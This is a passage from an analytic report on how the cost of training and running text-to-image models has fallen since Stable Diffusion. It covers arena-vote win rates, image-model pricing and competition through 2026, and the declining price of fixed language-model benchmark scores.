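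PixArt-α needed far fewer pictures, partly because it had better captions. Web captions often describe little of what is in the picture, so Chen and colleagues used LLaVA, an open model that describes images, to write new ones. For pictures from LAION, the collection behind Stable Diffusion, the new captions averaged 21 nouns, up from 6. For the more crowded photographs they chose for training, the average was 29. The model could therefore learn more from each picture. The team also started from a network that could already draw the categories in ImageNet, so the new model didn't have to learn what natural images look like from scratch.

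MicroDiT saves computation by processing only part of each picture. It is a transformer, a type of network that cuts the picture into patches, and its training cost is roughly:

training cost ∝ number of pictures × number of parameters × patches per picture

Dropping 75% of the patches at random means each training step needs much less computation, but the model learns nothing from the missing parts. Deferred masking reduces this loss by first passing all the patches through a small network that mixes information between them, then dropping three quarters of them. The remaining patches still give the large network some information about the whole picture.

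In a small-scale test by Sehwag and colleagues, plain masking scored 16.5, deferred masking 5.03, and no masking 3.79, where lower is better. These are described as FID scores in the paper's text, but one of its tables lists the 5.03 under a variant that uses CLIP. With the same amount of computation, deferred masking had an FID of 6.96, only slightly better than the 7.09 of a smaller network trained without masking.

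Their bill gives a rough idea of how much masking saved in the full run. They trained mostly with masking and finished each phase with some unmasked steps:

| Picture size | 1,000 masked steps | 1,000 unmasked steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | $3.20 | $9.03 |
| 512 × 512 | $12.60 | $37.80 |

Without masking, the run would have cost about $4,600, assuming the batch size was the same throughout. Masking reduced the cost by a factor of about 2.4. Sehwag and colleagues estimate that their model cost 1/118 as much to train as Stable Diffusion, so most of the saving must have come from other changes, such as shorter training on fewer, better-captioned pictures and a newer architecture.

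Pernias and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of a design. They trained a conventional latent diffusion model for about 25,000 GPU-hours, as long as Würstchen's main stage, using the autoencoder and text encoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1. A program that predicts which of two pictures people would prefer chose Würstchen's at least 96% of the time. However, Würstchen's second model took another 11,000 GPU-hours to train. Software speed also matters, since MosaicML estimated that a conventional model could complete all of Stable Diffusion 2's training in less than 25,000 GPU-hours.

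Some newer runs also use representation alignment, which adds a term to the training error to pull the model's internal description of a picture towards that of DINO, a network already trained to analyse images. According to Photoroom's *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models*, learning such descriptions is the bottleneck when computation is limited, so borrowing them often reduces the computation needed for the same quality. Photoroom's 24-hour run used this method, and also dropped the autoencoder to train directly on pixels. The switch to pixels probably didn't contribute to the savings, because *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training progresses much more slowly on pixels.

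### Fewer steps per picture

Few-step distillation has separately reduced the cost of generating a picture. It trains a student model to remove noise in one to four passes through the network, whereas Stable Diffusion typically takes about 50.

A student that minimised its average error would tend to produce a blur, because many different pictures could come from the same noisy start. One solution, adversarial distillation, adds a second network that learns to distinguish the student's pictures from the examples the student should imitate, while the student learns to make pictures that the second network mistakes for those examples. AMD notes that training a large model this way from scratch is unstable, so developers start with a diffusion model that already works.

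AMD's *Nitro-1-SD* is a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 made with this method. AMD reports that it needs 95.9% less computation than the original, but that its FID is 2.2% worse and its CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt, is 2.5% lower.

Shen and colleagues applied the same technique to E-MMDiT. Going from 20 steps to 4 or fewer raised its output from 18.8 to 39.4 pictures a second on one MI300X. Its GenEval score rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.67, but its score on another test of prompt-following fell from 81.6 to 78.8. Speed only doubled, presumably because the network was already so small that encoding the prompt and decoding the picture took much of the time. On the same chip, Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 3.6 pictures a second with 20 steps. At a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour, a GPU in constant use would produce about 64 pictures for a cent with Stable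 Diffusion 1.5 and about 700 with the distilled E-MMDiT.

Distillation itself takes little compute. *Diff-Instruct++* (2024) describes turning a PixArt model into a one-step generator in about two days on four A100s. That is 192 GPU-hours, around 1% of what PixArt-α took to train. Distillation also speeds up larger models such as Z-Image, whose fast version generates an image in eight passes and less than a second on an H800.

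### Whether the models were equally good

FID, the usual measure of quality, is a poor guide to whether a later model matches an earlier one. To compute it, researchers run real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network and record the network's internal values. If there were only one such value per picture, the score would be:

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

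Suppose the value has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for real pictures, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for generated pictures. The score is 1 + 0.25, or 1.25. The full calculation covers 2,048 values and how they vary together.

FID compares two whole collections of pictures, so it doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt. It may not measure fine detail either, since Pertinas and colleagues shrank every picture to 256 pixels across before scoring it. Scores also depend on the test set-up, so a small difference between FID scores from separate papers means very little. Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, scored 15.1 in the tests by Pertinas and colleagues and 9.12 in those by Sehwag and colleagues.

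FID rankings can also differ from people's preferences. Würstchen's FID of 23.6 was much worse than Stable Diffusion 2.1's, but in 3,343 comparisons on a varied set of prompts, people clearly preferred Würstchen. They had no clear preference when the prompts were captions of everyday photographs. Sehwag and colleagues trained one version of MicroDiT on real pictures alone and another on a mixture of real and AI-generated ones. The two had nearly identical FID scores and the same GenEval score, but GPT-4o, used in place of human judges, chose the version trained on the mixture in 63% of comparisons on one set of prompts and the other in 21%. Chen and colleagues also doubt that FID is an appropriate measure, though their own model's score was excellent.

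GenEval is better for checking whether models follow prompts equally well. MicroDiT scored 0.46, between Stable Diffusion 1.5's 0.43 and Stable Diffusion 2.1's 0.50, so it roughly matches them on this test. DALL-E 2 scored 0.52, which supports the impression in 2022 that it was ahead of Stable Diffusion. E-MMDiT's 0.66 is well above all of them, but developers can train a model specifically for GenEval. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) cites a method that raised a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 0.95 with about 90 H100-hours of this training. Shen and colleagues also trained on GenEval in an optional last stage, which raised E-MMDiT's score from 0.66 to 0.72, so 0.66 is the fairer figure to compare.

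Resolution is less of a problem. MicroDiT and the 288-hour version of E-MMDiT both generate images at 512 by 512 pixels, as the first Stable Diffusion did, and several of the other models generate images at higher resolutions.

The later models may be able to depict fewer things, which neither FID nor GenEval would show. Chen and colleagues counted the nouns that appeared more than ten times in the captions of several image datasets. They found 210,000 in LAION's original captions but only 23,000 in the dataset they used to train PixArt-α to relate words to images. An internal dataset that they added later had 152,000. Many of LAION's nouns are probably product names and other clutter, but some must be people, places and styles that a user might ask for.

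### Help from costlier models

The cheap runs also depend on work that someone else paid for. PixArt-α used captions written by LLaVA, a 4.3-billion-parameter text encoder from Google, and an autoencoder from the research behind Stable Diffusion. MicroDiT took its autoencoder from a later version of Stable Diffusion, and 15 million of its 37 million training pictures came from other image generators. Of E-MMDiT's 25 million training pictures, 13.9 million came from Midjourney and an open model called FLUX.1, and the last part of its main training used only those generated pictures. Photoroom's 24-hour run trained only on generated pictures.

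Stable Diffusion also built on earlier work, using a text encoder that OpenAI had released for free. But the later runs were also trained on images generated by more expensive models, which is a form of distillation. Someone who knew all of MicroDiT's methods in early 2022 still couldn't have trained it for $1,890, because many of its training images didn't exist yet. The low figures are realistic for a later developer who can download these materials, but they overstate how much training methods have improved.

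Z-Image is a partial exception. Alibaba's team trained it without pictures from other generators and built a filter to keep AI-generated images out. The team still used AI models to caption and sort the data. The $628,000 covers only the training runs.

### How much the rate depends on the pair

The time from Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022 to MicroDiT in July 2024 was 23 months. The annual factor for the cost of training is:

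(600,000 / 1,890)^(12/23) = about 20

The ratio is about 14 using $300,000, the lower figure for Stable Diffusion. It is about 12 when measured in A100-hours, because Sehwag and colleagues priced an A100-hour at $1.50, while the $600,000 figure is based on $4. The choice of price alone therefore moves the ratio from 12 to 20, before accounting for differences in quality.

Starting from MicroDiT and ending with Photoroom's run 20 months later gives a completely different answer:

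(1,890 / 1,500)^(12/20) = about 1.15

Even this small fall came from lower rental prices. MicroDiT took 505 H100-hours at $3.75 each, while Photoroom used more computation, 768 hours on the newer H200, at $2 each. Photoroom had set itself a budget of one day and was aiming for a better model at twice the resolution, not the cheapest copy of an old one, so the increase doesn't show that progress stopped in 2024. E-MMDiT used fewer GPU-hours than MicroDiT, although on a more powerful chip, and scored much higher on GenEval, which suggests that costs kept falling.

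Alibaba's team spent more than half a million dollars on computing for Z-Image in 2025, about as much as Stable Diffusion's final run had cost in 2022. Better methods and chips had made Stable Diffusion's level of quality very cheap to reproduce by then, but Alibaba's team wanted to compete with the leaders, and it considers Z-Image a rival to the best commercial models.

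## Prices, quality and companies in image generation since 2022

People who compared Z-Image's pictures with those of the best commercial models mostly preferred the commercial ones. Their votes, together with published prices, show how the image market changed from DALL-E 2 to December 2026. They also help show whether the market meets the three tests of commoditisation: interchangeability, free switching, and prices near the cost of serving.

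### Turning votes into win rates

The votes come from arenas, websites where a voter sees a prompt and two pictures from unnamed models and picks the better one. Software then finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. These are called Elo scores, after a rating system for chess players, and a gap between two scores corresponds to an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

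In September 2026, the fast version of Z-Image scored 941 on the *Text to Image Leaderboard* run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. GPT Image 1.5, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 1105. With that 164-point lead, OpenAI's model should win 72% of votes between the two, calculated as 1/(1 + 10^(−164/400)). A 100-point lead gives 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

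Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every model's score would leave all the win rates unchanged. Scores from different dates or websites therefore can't be compared directly. For example, GPT Image 2 had 1339 points on Artificial Analysis' table in June 2026 and 1171 in September. Even the gap between two unchanged models can change. Over the same months, GPT Image 2's lead over one version of Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super grew from 109 points to 178. For long-run trends, it is safest to compare scores within a single table.

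### What a picture costs

The September table lists 165 models with their release dates and prices, so prices can be traced back to 2022. For each year, the table below shows the highest-rated closed model that has a listed price, alongside a cheap model from the same year. Prices are for one 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image at the model's default settings.

| Year | Leading closed model with a price | Score | Cents per picture | Cheap model | Score | Cents per picture |
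|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 542 | 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 548 | 0.39 |
| 2023 | DALL-E 3 | 776 | 4.0 | Stable Diffusion XL | 677 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 915 | 4.0 | FLUX.1 schnell | 803 | 0.3 |
| 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 (high) | 1105 | 13.3 | FLUX.2 dev Flash | 984 | 0.5 |
| 2026, to September | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | 1195 | 21.1 | Meta's Muse Image | 1112 | 1.0 |

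The prices in the table are from 2026 and may differ from those at launch. Some are odd. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weakest model listed, costs 4.4 cents, more than eleven times as much as its better successor, presumably because nobody has had a reason to update the price.

The price of the best picture has risen about tenfold since DALL-E 2. Part of the increase comes from the settings. OpenAI now charges for pictures by the token. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI GPT Images 2.5 delivers higher quality* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as finding that version 2.5 cost the same as version 2, at $30 per million output tokens. At that rate, 21 cents buys about 7,000 tokens. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026), a software directory entry, gives the same rate for the models OpenAI released in November.

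A buyer who chooses a lower setting pays much less. Arena (2026), another voting site, put the median cost of a picture from GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at 4 cents on 29 November, when the model led its art ranking. At $30 per million tokens, 4 cents buys about 1,300 tokens. So a picture from the best model costs either about the same as one from DALL-E 3 did in 2023 or about five times as much, depending on the settings. Neither price is lower than what OpenAI charged for DALL-E 2.

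The price of an older level of quality has fallen a great deal. DALL-E 3 cost 4 cents a picture when it appeared in September 2023. In February 2025, ByteDance released Infinity 8B, which has a much higher score (874 against 776) and a listed price of 0.17 cents. That is a factor of 23.5 in 17 months:

(4.0 / 0.17)^(12/17) = about 9.3 per year

Prices fell at a similar rate after GPT Image 1 was released in April 2025. That model scores 1010 and costs 16.7 cents at its high setting. Muse Image, released 15 months later, scores 1112 and costs 1 cent, so the price of matching GPT Image 1's score fell by a factor of about 9.5 a year.

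The price of an image of DALL-E 2's quality fell by a factor of only about 2.8 a year, from 2 cents in September 2022 to 0.15 cents for Nvidia's Sana Sprint in March 2025. The fall may have been slower because images of that quality were already so cheap. At a fifth of a cent, the overhead of handling a request starts to matter, and few customers would change supplier to save a tenth of a cent.

Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) gives the newest prices in this market, dated 3 December 2026: 1.5 cents for a one-megapixel picture in the model's fast mode and 3 cents in its quality mode, including any pictures the customer supplies for editing. The German company sells access to the model and will license the weights to businesses that want to run it themselves, but this is not a public release. It says the model beats Google's Nano Banana 2.1 in outside rankings. That puts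 it some way from the top, since Nano Banana 2.1 was thirteenth in Arena's art ranking four days earlier, 148 points behind the leader.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

The same September table shows how the best closed model compared with the best downloadable one at the end of each year. The comparison includes Midjourney, although it has no listed price.

| Date | Best closed model | Score | Best downloadable model | Score | Gap | Closed model's expected win rate |
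|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 548 | −6 | 49% |
| End of 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 | Stable Diffusion XL | 677 | 197 | 76% |
| End of 2024 | Imagen 3 | 915 | FLUX.1 dev | 841 | 74 | 60% |
| End of 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1105 | FLUX.2 dev | 1000 | 105 | 65% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 | Qwen-Image-2.1 | 1035 | 160 | 72% |

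The first row provides some of the evidence that was missing in 2022. Voters rate Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, 87 points below DALL-E 2, which means DALL-E 2 should win about 62% of votes against it. Stable Diffusion 2.1, released that December, ties with DALL-E 2, so an open model matched DALL-E 2 about eight months after OpenAI previewed it, at roughly a fifth of the listed price. But the table has no Midjourney model from 2022, so the tie doesn't show that open models had caught up with every closed one.

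Since then the gap has widened, narrowed and widened again. It was smallest in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1. The downloadable version, FLUX.1 dev, was 49 points behind the closed version, FLUX.1 pro, which was then the best model in the table. That gap corresponds to a 57% win rate for pro over dev.

Arena's figures also show the gap between the leading model and the best open (downloadable) one growing in 2026. On 19 January, an OpenAI model led with 1238 points, and the best open model, from the Chinese company Tencent, had 1150. That 88-point gap corresponds to a 62% win rate for the leader. By 3 June, the leader had 1384 points and the best open model, from Ideogram, had 1204, a gap of 180 points and a win rate of 74%. The top score had risen by 146 points in under five months, and the best open score by 54.

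The newest figure covers only art prompts. On 29 November, Arena gave GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst 1,422 points and reported that the best open model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, had 86% of that score, which implies about 1,223 points. The percentage doesn't measure relative quality, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. But the gap of about 200 points implies that voters would prefer Sunburst's picture about 76% of the time and the free model's about 24%.

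Early scores of new models can be misleading. In mid-December 2025, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), from the same site under its earlier name, scored OpenAI's leading model at 1264, plus or minus 7 points, after 8,871 votes. A month later, OpenAI's leader, probably the same model, had 1238 points after 45,800 votes. The score of Tencent's open model had changed by only 2 points, so the gap between the two companies' models shrank from 112 to 88 points without any improvement in open models.

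Open models are about ten months behind closed ones, which is closer than a 72% win rate might suggest. Qwen-Image-2.1 reached 1035 points in September 2026, and the first closed model to pass that score on Artificial Analysis' table was Google's Nano Banana Pro in November 2025. Midjourney v6 reached 874 points in December 2023, and a downloadable model matched it 14 months later. A lag of about a year can mean a small or large gap in scores, depending on how much the leading models improve during that year.

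### Stability AI and the team that left it

Stability AI earned little from Stable Diffusion's popularity. Forbes reported in March 2024 that the company had been on course to spend about $99 million on rented computing in 2023 and had expected only about $11 million in revenue. It had also fallen behind on its bills from Amazon and other cloud providers. Mostaque resigned as chief executive that month.

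Stability AI's troubles are weak evidence that the market couldn't support a developer of open models. The company gave Stable Diffusion away, and other firms were hosting it within days of its release, so Stability AI could not charge much for it. But the company also chose to spend heavily on experiments, and a more careful one with the same revenue might have survived comfortably.

Keeping up with the best image models was also getting more expensive. Stable Diffusion 3, which Stability AI announced in February 2024, reportedly cost about $10 million, nearly 17 times the $600,000 figure for the first version. The two figures may not cover the same expenses.

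Stability AI also became less open with its best models. In June 2024 it released the weights of a smaller version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while offering a larger one through its paid service. Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena* warned at the time that the downloadable model might be worse, and the votes support this. Medium scores 720 and the large version 838, so the large version would be expected to win 66% of comparisons between the two. In October the company released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which scores 839. Artificial Analysis lists nothing newer from Stability AI.

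By then several of the model's original researchers, including Rombach and Esser, had left and founded Black Forest Labs. Willison (2024), in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API*, thought they had found a "potentially workable business model". The company released its smallest and fastest model, FLUX.1 schnell, under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. FLUX.1 dev was free to download but only for non-commercial use, and the best model, FLUX.1 pro, stayed closed. Schnell scores 803 and is listed at 0.3 cents a picture, dev scores 841 and is listed at 2.5 cents, and pro scores 890 and is listed at 5 cents.

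Even the small FLUX.2 models had different licences depending on their size. According to rgb.ir's *The FLUX.2 family*, a reference page on image models, three of the six versions were downloadable. Businesses could use the 4-billion-parameter Klein for free, but the 9-billion-parameter Klein had a non-commercial licence. Voters rate the larger model 80 points higher, so a company that wanted an unrestricted licence had to accept a model that would lose about 61% of votes against the larger one.

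Black Forest Labs followed with FLUX 3 in July 2026, at first only for early customers. *FLUX 3* (2026) describes a model that learns from images, video and sound together. In October the company released the weights of a smaller image model, described in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). The smaller model has 5.6 billion parameters and runs on a gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The company also runs it for customers, from 0.9 cents a picture. In the company's own tests it beat every other open model in the comparison, including Qwen-Image-2.1, which Arena still named as the best open model for art six weeks later.

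According to *Black Forest Labs*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, the company charges per image and sells annual commercial licences, with distribution through Microsoft and Adobe. Its free models attract developers, who must pay if they want the best quality or a commercial licence. In 2022, by contrast, Stability AI gave away its best model, including for commercial use.

Other developers also release some models openly and keep others closed. Alibaba has released the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1 but not those of Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, which came out two months earlier and scores 53 points higher. Ideogram released version 4.0 openly in June, but Black Forest Labs lists Ideogram 4.5 among closed models. The supply of cheap, good image models therefore depends partly on companies that have a reason to hold back their best ones.

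### How close the market is to a commodity

Image models seem most interchangeable in the middle of Artificial Analysis' table, where 39 models from 17 companies score between 985 and 1035 points. The best of them would beat the worst in only 57% of votes, and most pairs are closer. A designer who needs an illustration for a blog post could probably use any of them.

Sellers of downloadable models also compete strongly with one another. Ideogram charges 6 cents a picture for version 4.0, which scores 1003. Fal, a company that hosts other developers' models, offers a faster version for 0.75 cents that scores 983. Customers who switch save almost 90% and get a picture that voters would prefer to the original version's 47% of the time. Black Forest Labs charges 1.2 cents for FLUX.2 dev, while Fal's fastest version of it costs 0.5 cents and scores 16 points lower. The savings come partly from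 few-step distillation, so Fal is selling a model that is cheaper to run as well as accepting a lower price.

Near the top, newcomers with enough money can catch up quickly. Microsoft's first image model scored 864 in November 2025. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported second place for the newer model in August 2026, and Artificial Analysis gives it 1148 points, 284 more than the first. Five companies, led by OpenAI, hold the first seven places on the September table.

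Prices, however, vary more than a commodity's would. Among those 39 closely matched models, listed prices range from 0.8 cents to 25 cents a picture. The most expensive model costs 31 times as much as the cheapest and scores slightly lower. Either few customers pay the high prices, or they are paying for something other than the quality that voters see, such as a higher resolution, a licence that their lawyers accept, or a tool that their designers already use.

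Prices also seem to remain well above the cost of computing, even for a small model with open weights. Nvidia found that FLUX 3 Image Klein takes 0.55 seconds to make a picture on a GB300, one of the company's newest data-centre chips. If a GB300 cost $6 an hour, the computing for each picture would cost about 0.09 cents, while Black Forest Labs charges at least 0.9 cents. The real cost is higher because chips stand idle between requests and the service also processes the prompt and delivers the picture, but a tenfold difference still leaves room for a healthy margin. Outsiders can't make even this rough calculation for closed models like GPT Image 2.5.

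The price premium for the best model depends on the source. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 at its maximum setting for over five times the price of Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, with an expected win rate of 57% against it. In Arena's art ranking, the Microsoft model has a median cost of 9 cents a picture and the OpenAI model 4 cents. Most of the top 15 models there cost between 2 and 6 cents. At the settings Arena uses, the leading companies charge broadly similar prices and OpenAI gets no obvious premium for ranking first. This fits a competitive market better than the list prices at maximum settings do.

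A software company that sends prompts to a model and gets pictures back can easily switch to another model, but switching is harder for someone who makes pictures inside a chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion pictures a week across ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex, and its service for developers. That is about 140 times the rate of November 2022, when DALL-E users made 4 million a day. Many of the people making these pictures never chose an image model. They asked ChatGPT for a picture and got one from OpenAI, without seeing a separate price.

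### Text, editing and language models

The same record could also mean that the closed developers used their language models to pull ahead again. Stable Diffusion's text encoder only matched words to pictures. Google's Nano Banana models are versions of Gemini, its main language model, and users of GPT Image can refine a picture over several rounds of conversation. Such a system can interpret requests using what the language model has learned, which should help most with long instructions, diagrams and lettering.

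The first Stable Diffusion couldn't write legible text. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, shows how much image models have improved since. He gave the model a line chart of spending on coding agents and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully. The model added a raccoon in a lab coat with a clipboard in front of the chart, and kept the title, axes and blue line.

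Some of the recent gains have also been largest in lettering. Microsoft says that MAI-Image-2.6 improved by 79 points overall over the previous version and by 91 for pictures containing text. The timing also fits, because the gap between closed and open models grew in 2025 and 2026, when these integrated systems led the rankings. But none of this isolates the effect of the language model, because the leading companies also have more computing power and data, and no one has published a test that holds those constant.

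Downloadable models can edit images too. FLUX 3 Image Klein can combine up to ten reference images and keep changes inside a box that the user draws. If closed models' lead in editing lasts about as long as their earlier leads did, downloadable models should reach the level of GPT Image 2.5 in the second half of 2027, though closed developers will presumably be selling something better by then.

### What the votes leave out

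A win rate is an average over many prompts, so it can hide large differences between kinds of prompt. Suppose half the prompts ask for simple scenes and half for posters with a lot of text. If the closed model wins 50% of votes on the scenes and 94% on the posters, its overall win rate is 72%, the same as GPT Image 2.5's over Qwen-Image-2.1. Customers who want simple scenes could then use either model, but those who want posters would need the closed one. If the closed model instead won 72% of votes on every kind of prompt, it would have a modest advantage that most buyers might forgo at a high enough price.

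Arenas also measure which images people like rather than which are correct. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings from a Chinese technology news site, notes that the scores reflect subjective preference and that differences within the margin of error count as ties. A voter who glances at two diagrams of a heart may well choose the prettier one, even if its valves are in the wrong place. Henry, who built a competing test called ImageBench, objects that arena votes don't help practitioners understand why a model suits a specific task. His test scores text, spatial reasoning, realism and truthfulness separately, though it uses AI judges alongside people.

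Midjourney's results are a reason not to read too much into the rankings. Its version 6 ranked first when Artificial Analysis opened its arena, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. The company then released version 6.1, which voters rate 27 points lower. Either Midjourney made its product worse, or it was improving something that voters don't reward when they see two pictures for a few seconds.

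Votes on single pictures also leave out much of what a business pays for. A shop with 50,000 products needs the same jacket to look the same in every photograph, and it needs the pictures quickly and with clear rights to use them. If even one picture in a hundred is bad, checking them all may cost more than generating them. At 1.5 cents each, FLUX 3.1 Image would make all 50,000 for $750, while GPT Image 2.5 at its maximum setting would cost about $10,500. If an employee on $30 an hour spends a minute on each picture, the checking costs $25,000. The more expensive model would be the better buy if it reduced that checking cost by more than about $9,750.

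## How fast the price of a fixed language-model score has fallen

Price declines are easier to measure for language models than for image generators, because many language-model tests have right answers and most developers publish their rates. Researchers can pick a score, list the models that reach it, and follow the lowest price over time. Several groups have done something like this since 2025, and their estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

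### What GPT-4's scores cost later

Epoch AI published the widest range in March 2025. Its researchers tracked the lowest price of matching well-known models' scores on six tests. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices, since the logarithm of a price that falls by the same factor every year follows a straight line.

One of the tests is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens, a blend of three parts input at $30 and one part output at $60. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% for 12 cents:

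(37.50 / 0.12)^(1/1.75) = about 27 per year

The fitted line gives a fall by a factor of about 40 per year. It starts at $53, which is more than OpenAI charged, and ends at 8 cents, which is less than Phi 4 cost. A single annual rate doesn't describe the path of the price very well, because nearly all of the fall came early. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash matched GPT-4's score for 13 cents in May 2024, so the price fell almost 290-fold in 14 months and then hardly changed for seven. Measured only up to May 2024, the price fell by a factor of more than 130 per year.

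A score of 33% is also a low bar, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. With only 198 questions, luck typically moves a score like GPT-4's by about three points.

The measured fall in price depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the choice of dates. The table shows the falling price of matching GPT-4's score on four of the six tests, starting each time from $37.50 in March 2023.

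| Test | GPT-4's result | Last record-low price | Annual factor, first to last price | Annual factor, fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86% | $0.18, Feb 2025 | 17 | 16 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 33% | $0.12, Dec 2024 | 27 | 40 |
| Chatbot Arena (people's votes) | 1,186 points | $0.07, Oct 2024 | 56 | 77 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67% | $0.10, July 2024 | 78 | 36 |

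Each price series ends at its last record low, which overstates how fast the price fell. If no cheaper model matched GPT-4 on HumanEval between July 2024 and February 2025, extending that series to February would reduce its annual rate of decline from a factor of 78 to about 23.

The figure of 900 comes from a very short series. GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and seven months later Phi 4 did as well for 12 cents. That 62-fold fall, based on only four models, was then extrapolated to a full year. The lowest figure, 9, is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, which five later models matched at successively lower prices over 19 months.

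### Pricing the whole test

A price per token can mislead when newer models use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the number of tokens that each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged for them, which gives the cost of running the whole test. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each test they fitted this equation:

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

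logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score))

Here t is the date in years. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. β₂ measures how the cost of a given score changes over time. That cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, so a β₂ of −1.67 means it falls by a factor of 5.3.

The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, since a buyer who cares only about score and cost would ignore it. In the table, AIME is a practice version of a hard American mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified is a test of fixing real software bugs.

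| Test | Annual factor, best-value models | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | 90% interval | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 to 9.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 | 1.9 to 11.3 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | – | – | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as prices falling by a factor of five to ten a year. The SWE-bench estimate rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes factors below 1, which would mean that prices rose. Unfortunately, the evidence is thinnest for software, which is one of the main reasons businesses buy these models.

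The choice of models pushes the estimates up. Across all open-weight models, the factor on GPQA Diamond is 1.2, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4, so there is no clear evidence that a typical open model got cheaper for its score. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers often had other goals, such as speed or skills that these tests miss. The paper also excludes price increases caused by cheap hosts dropping old models. That is reasonable for measuring technical progress, but customers who depended on those hosts did have to pay more.

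Higher scores got cheaper much faster than lower ones. Gundlach and colleagues divided the GPQA Diamond results into score bands and found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the bottom one. One possible reason is that developers used distillation and other efficient designs more for strong models. Another is that models had reached the top band only recently, so its price had just begun to fall.

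### How much of the fall is technical

Since competition among hosts should keep open-weight prices close to cost, Gundlach and colleagues treat the open-weight trend as technical progress, and the extra fall among all models as shrinking margins. They then divide out the improvement in hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Algorithmic progress is what remains:

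GPQA Diamond: 5.3 = 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (margins)

AIME: 11.7 = 3.3 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 2.5 (margins)

The estimated factor of about 3 for algorithms is similar on both tests, but its 90% intervals run from about 1.4 to almost 8. The estimates for margins are even less reliable. The same companies sell the same models to people with science questions and people with mathematics questions, so their margins are unlikely to have shrunk by 13% for one group and 60% for the other. Much of the difference is probably noise or reflects models that suit one test better.

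The best sign of shrinking margins is that the price of closed models scoring between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond dropped suddenly, while the price of open models in that range did not. A technical advance would probably have affected both, so Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused the drop.

The hardware figure is also slightly uncertain. It comes from a study titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, and a 30% improvement is a factor of 1.3, not 1.43. With 1.3, the factor for algorithms would be about 3.6.

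### How serving gets cheaper

Algorithmic progress, in this broad sense, includes better-trained models and better ways of running them. An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how much the way a model is run can matter. A model with 80 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 160 gigabytes. Chips that read 4 terabytes a second need 40 milliseconds to read all the weights, which they must do for every new token. A single customer therefore gets 25 tokens a second, or 90,000 an hour. If the chips rent for $3.60 an hour, a million tokens cost $40.

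| Setup | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| One customer at a time, two-byte weights | $40.00 |
| 50 customers served together | $0.80 |
| The same, with one-byte weights | $0.40 |
| The same, with a model a tenth of the size | $0.04 |

Batching, or serving many customers with each read of the weights, gives the largest saving here, but it has limits. The chips must also hold the text of every customer's conversation in memory, and in a large enough batch the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so adding customers slows everyone down. A provider also needs 50 customers at the same moment, which favours big providers over small ones.

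Low-precision weights save money because the chips have fewer bytes to read. Developers round each weight to one byte, or even half a byte. Rounding can make the answers slightly worse, so two hosts that charge different prices for the same open model may also differ slightly in quality.

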